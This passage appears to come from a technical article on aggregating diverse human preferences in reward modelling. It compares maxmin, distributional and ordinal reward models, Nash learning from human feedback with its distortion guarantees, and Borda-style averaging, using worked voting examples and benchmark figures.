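Even if the developer knows the types, someone has to decide how to weigh them. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) aims to maximise the reward of the worst-off group. In the example with A, B and C, where each group's first, second and third choices have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, this means choosing A a third of the time and B the rest, which gives both groups an average utility of 2/3. The result depends on identifying the worst-off group correctly, and a very small group can have as much influence as a large one.

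Another response is to learn a range of scores for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. In one version, the network gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation τ, and predicts that i beats j with probability

Φ((μ_i − μ_j)/√(τ_i² + τ_j²)).

This is Thurstone's model with a different spread for each response. A large spread suggests that hidden context affects opinions of that response.

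On HH-RLHF, the observable part of the responses accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent for the two combined. The method therefore detected the conflict without data on which instructions the annotators had followed. Detecting the conflict didn't by itself prevent jailbreaks. The distributional models scored harmful answers higher in 30 to 32 per cent of cases, slightly more often than the ordinary model did. When Siththaranjan and colleagues judged each response by the bottom 1 per cent of its distribution, the rate fell to 13 per cent for a second version, which learns a probability for each of several possible scores. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the ordinary model.

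*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a similar method, with a fixed scale of ratings. Its 32-billion-parameter model averaged 68.5 per cent on three benchmarks, against 64.3 per cent for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model. The models differ in size, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the method.

Both methods treat the scores of two responses as independent, which can cause errors when people's opinions of the two are correlated. Everyone in the example prefers B to C, but if we draw a score for B from one random annotator and a score for C from another, B wins only 88 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. So even a model with exactly the right distribution for each response would mispredict this pair.

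Developers could also ask for ratings, since Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary regression on utilities recovers their averages. But people use rating scales in different ways, which is the problem that led Bradley and Terry to comparisons. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) takes a third approach and tries to estimate average utility from comparisons by people with different preferences. It points out that when utility is a weighted sum of features, only the direction of the average weights matters. Doubling them all has the same effect on the language model as halving the KL penalty.

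### Preferences without a score

A general preference model is a network that reads two responses together and estimates the probability that people prefer the first. Like the generative models that compare responses directly, it can represent cyclic preferences but provides no score to maximise, so the developer needs another definition of the best policy.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind introduced, treats the problem as a game. Two language models answer the same prompt, and the one whose response people prefer wins. The solution is a policy that wins at least half the time on average against any rival policy. As in RLHF, developers add a KL penalty.

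Without the penalty, the policy always gives A in the example with A, B and C. In Condorcet's paradox, it gives each response a third of the time. Now suppose people prefer A to B 80 per cent of the time, B to C 80 per cent and C to A 60 per cent, as in Table 1. The policy then gives A and C three times in seven each and B once in seven, even though the Bradley-Terry model ranks C last.

Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no tied votes, the solution is a single response exactly when one response beats all the others by majority vote. With random rankings, this becomes less likely as the number of responses, n, grows, and for three labellers the probability falls roughly as 1/√n. They conclude that Nash learning usually preserves some variety, whereas RLHF without a KL penalty always settles on one response. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, both methods choose the same response.

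Nash learning also achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion, however the developer chooses the pairs. The proof by Gölz and colleagues is short. For utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(s(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ s(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(s) − 1/2)/s.

Let u be the utility of a response from the Nash policy and v the utility of a response from the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half the time, so the left side is at least zero on average, and so is the right side. The highest average utility is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ) times the Nash policy's average utility. This is the same limit as before, 2.53 at s = 5.

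The guarantee covers the population as a whole, but some groups may do much worse. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend it to every group on a list, even if the groups overlap, by letting the language model respond differently to different groups. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. Average distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The language model must be given each user's group memberships, and small groups require more data.

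Nash learning also has practical drawbacks. Picking the best of 500 responses takes 500 evaluations with an ordinary reward model, but comparing every pair takes 124,750. Training also has to find the equilibrium of a game in which each model's target changes as the other improves.

### The case for a Borda average

In the example with A, B and C, Nash learning gives everyone A, the last choice of 45 per cent of annotators. The Bradley-Terry reward is highest for B, which is everyone's first or second choice. If people value their first, second and third choices at 1, 0.5 and 0, the average utilities equal the Borda scores, so B has the highest average utility. A developer who doesn't know how strongly people feel could reasonably choose B.

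Halpern and colleagues describe Borda scoring as favouring widely acceptable responses over those with strong support from a narrower group. This suits a chatbot that has to give everyone the same answer. Critics usually object that it favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. It also ignores how strongly people prefer one response to another. This protects the majority from a few people with extreme views, but it led to the wrong answer for the students who needed a grant.

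A single score is also easy to optimise. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* proposes a replacement for the Bradley-Terry model, but it notes that the Bradley-Terry loss pushes the scores of chosen and rejected responses far apart, and that the resulting steep differences help training.

Borda scoring is harder to justify when nobody has chosen the responses it averages over. B's lead over A depends on how often C appears in the data, and C may be there only because a language model happened to write it. A developer can partly avoid this problem by drawing pairs from a deliberately chosen set of responses, with near-duplicates merged, and by comparing responses that the finished model is likely to give.
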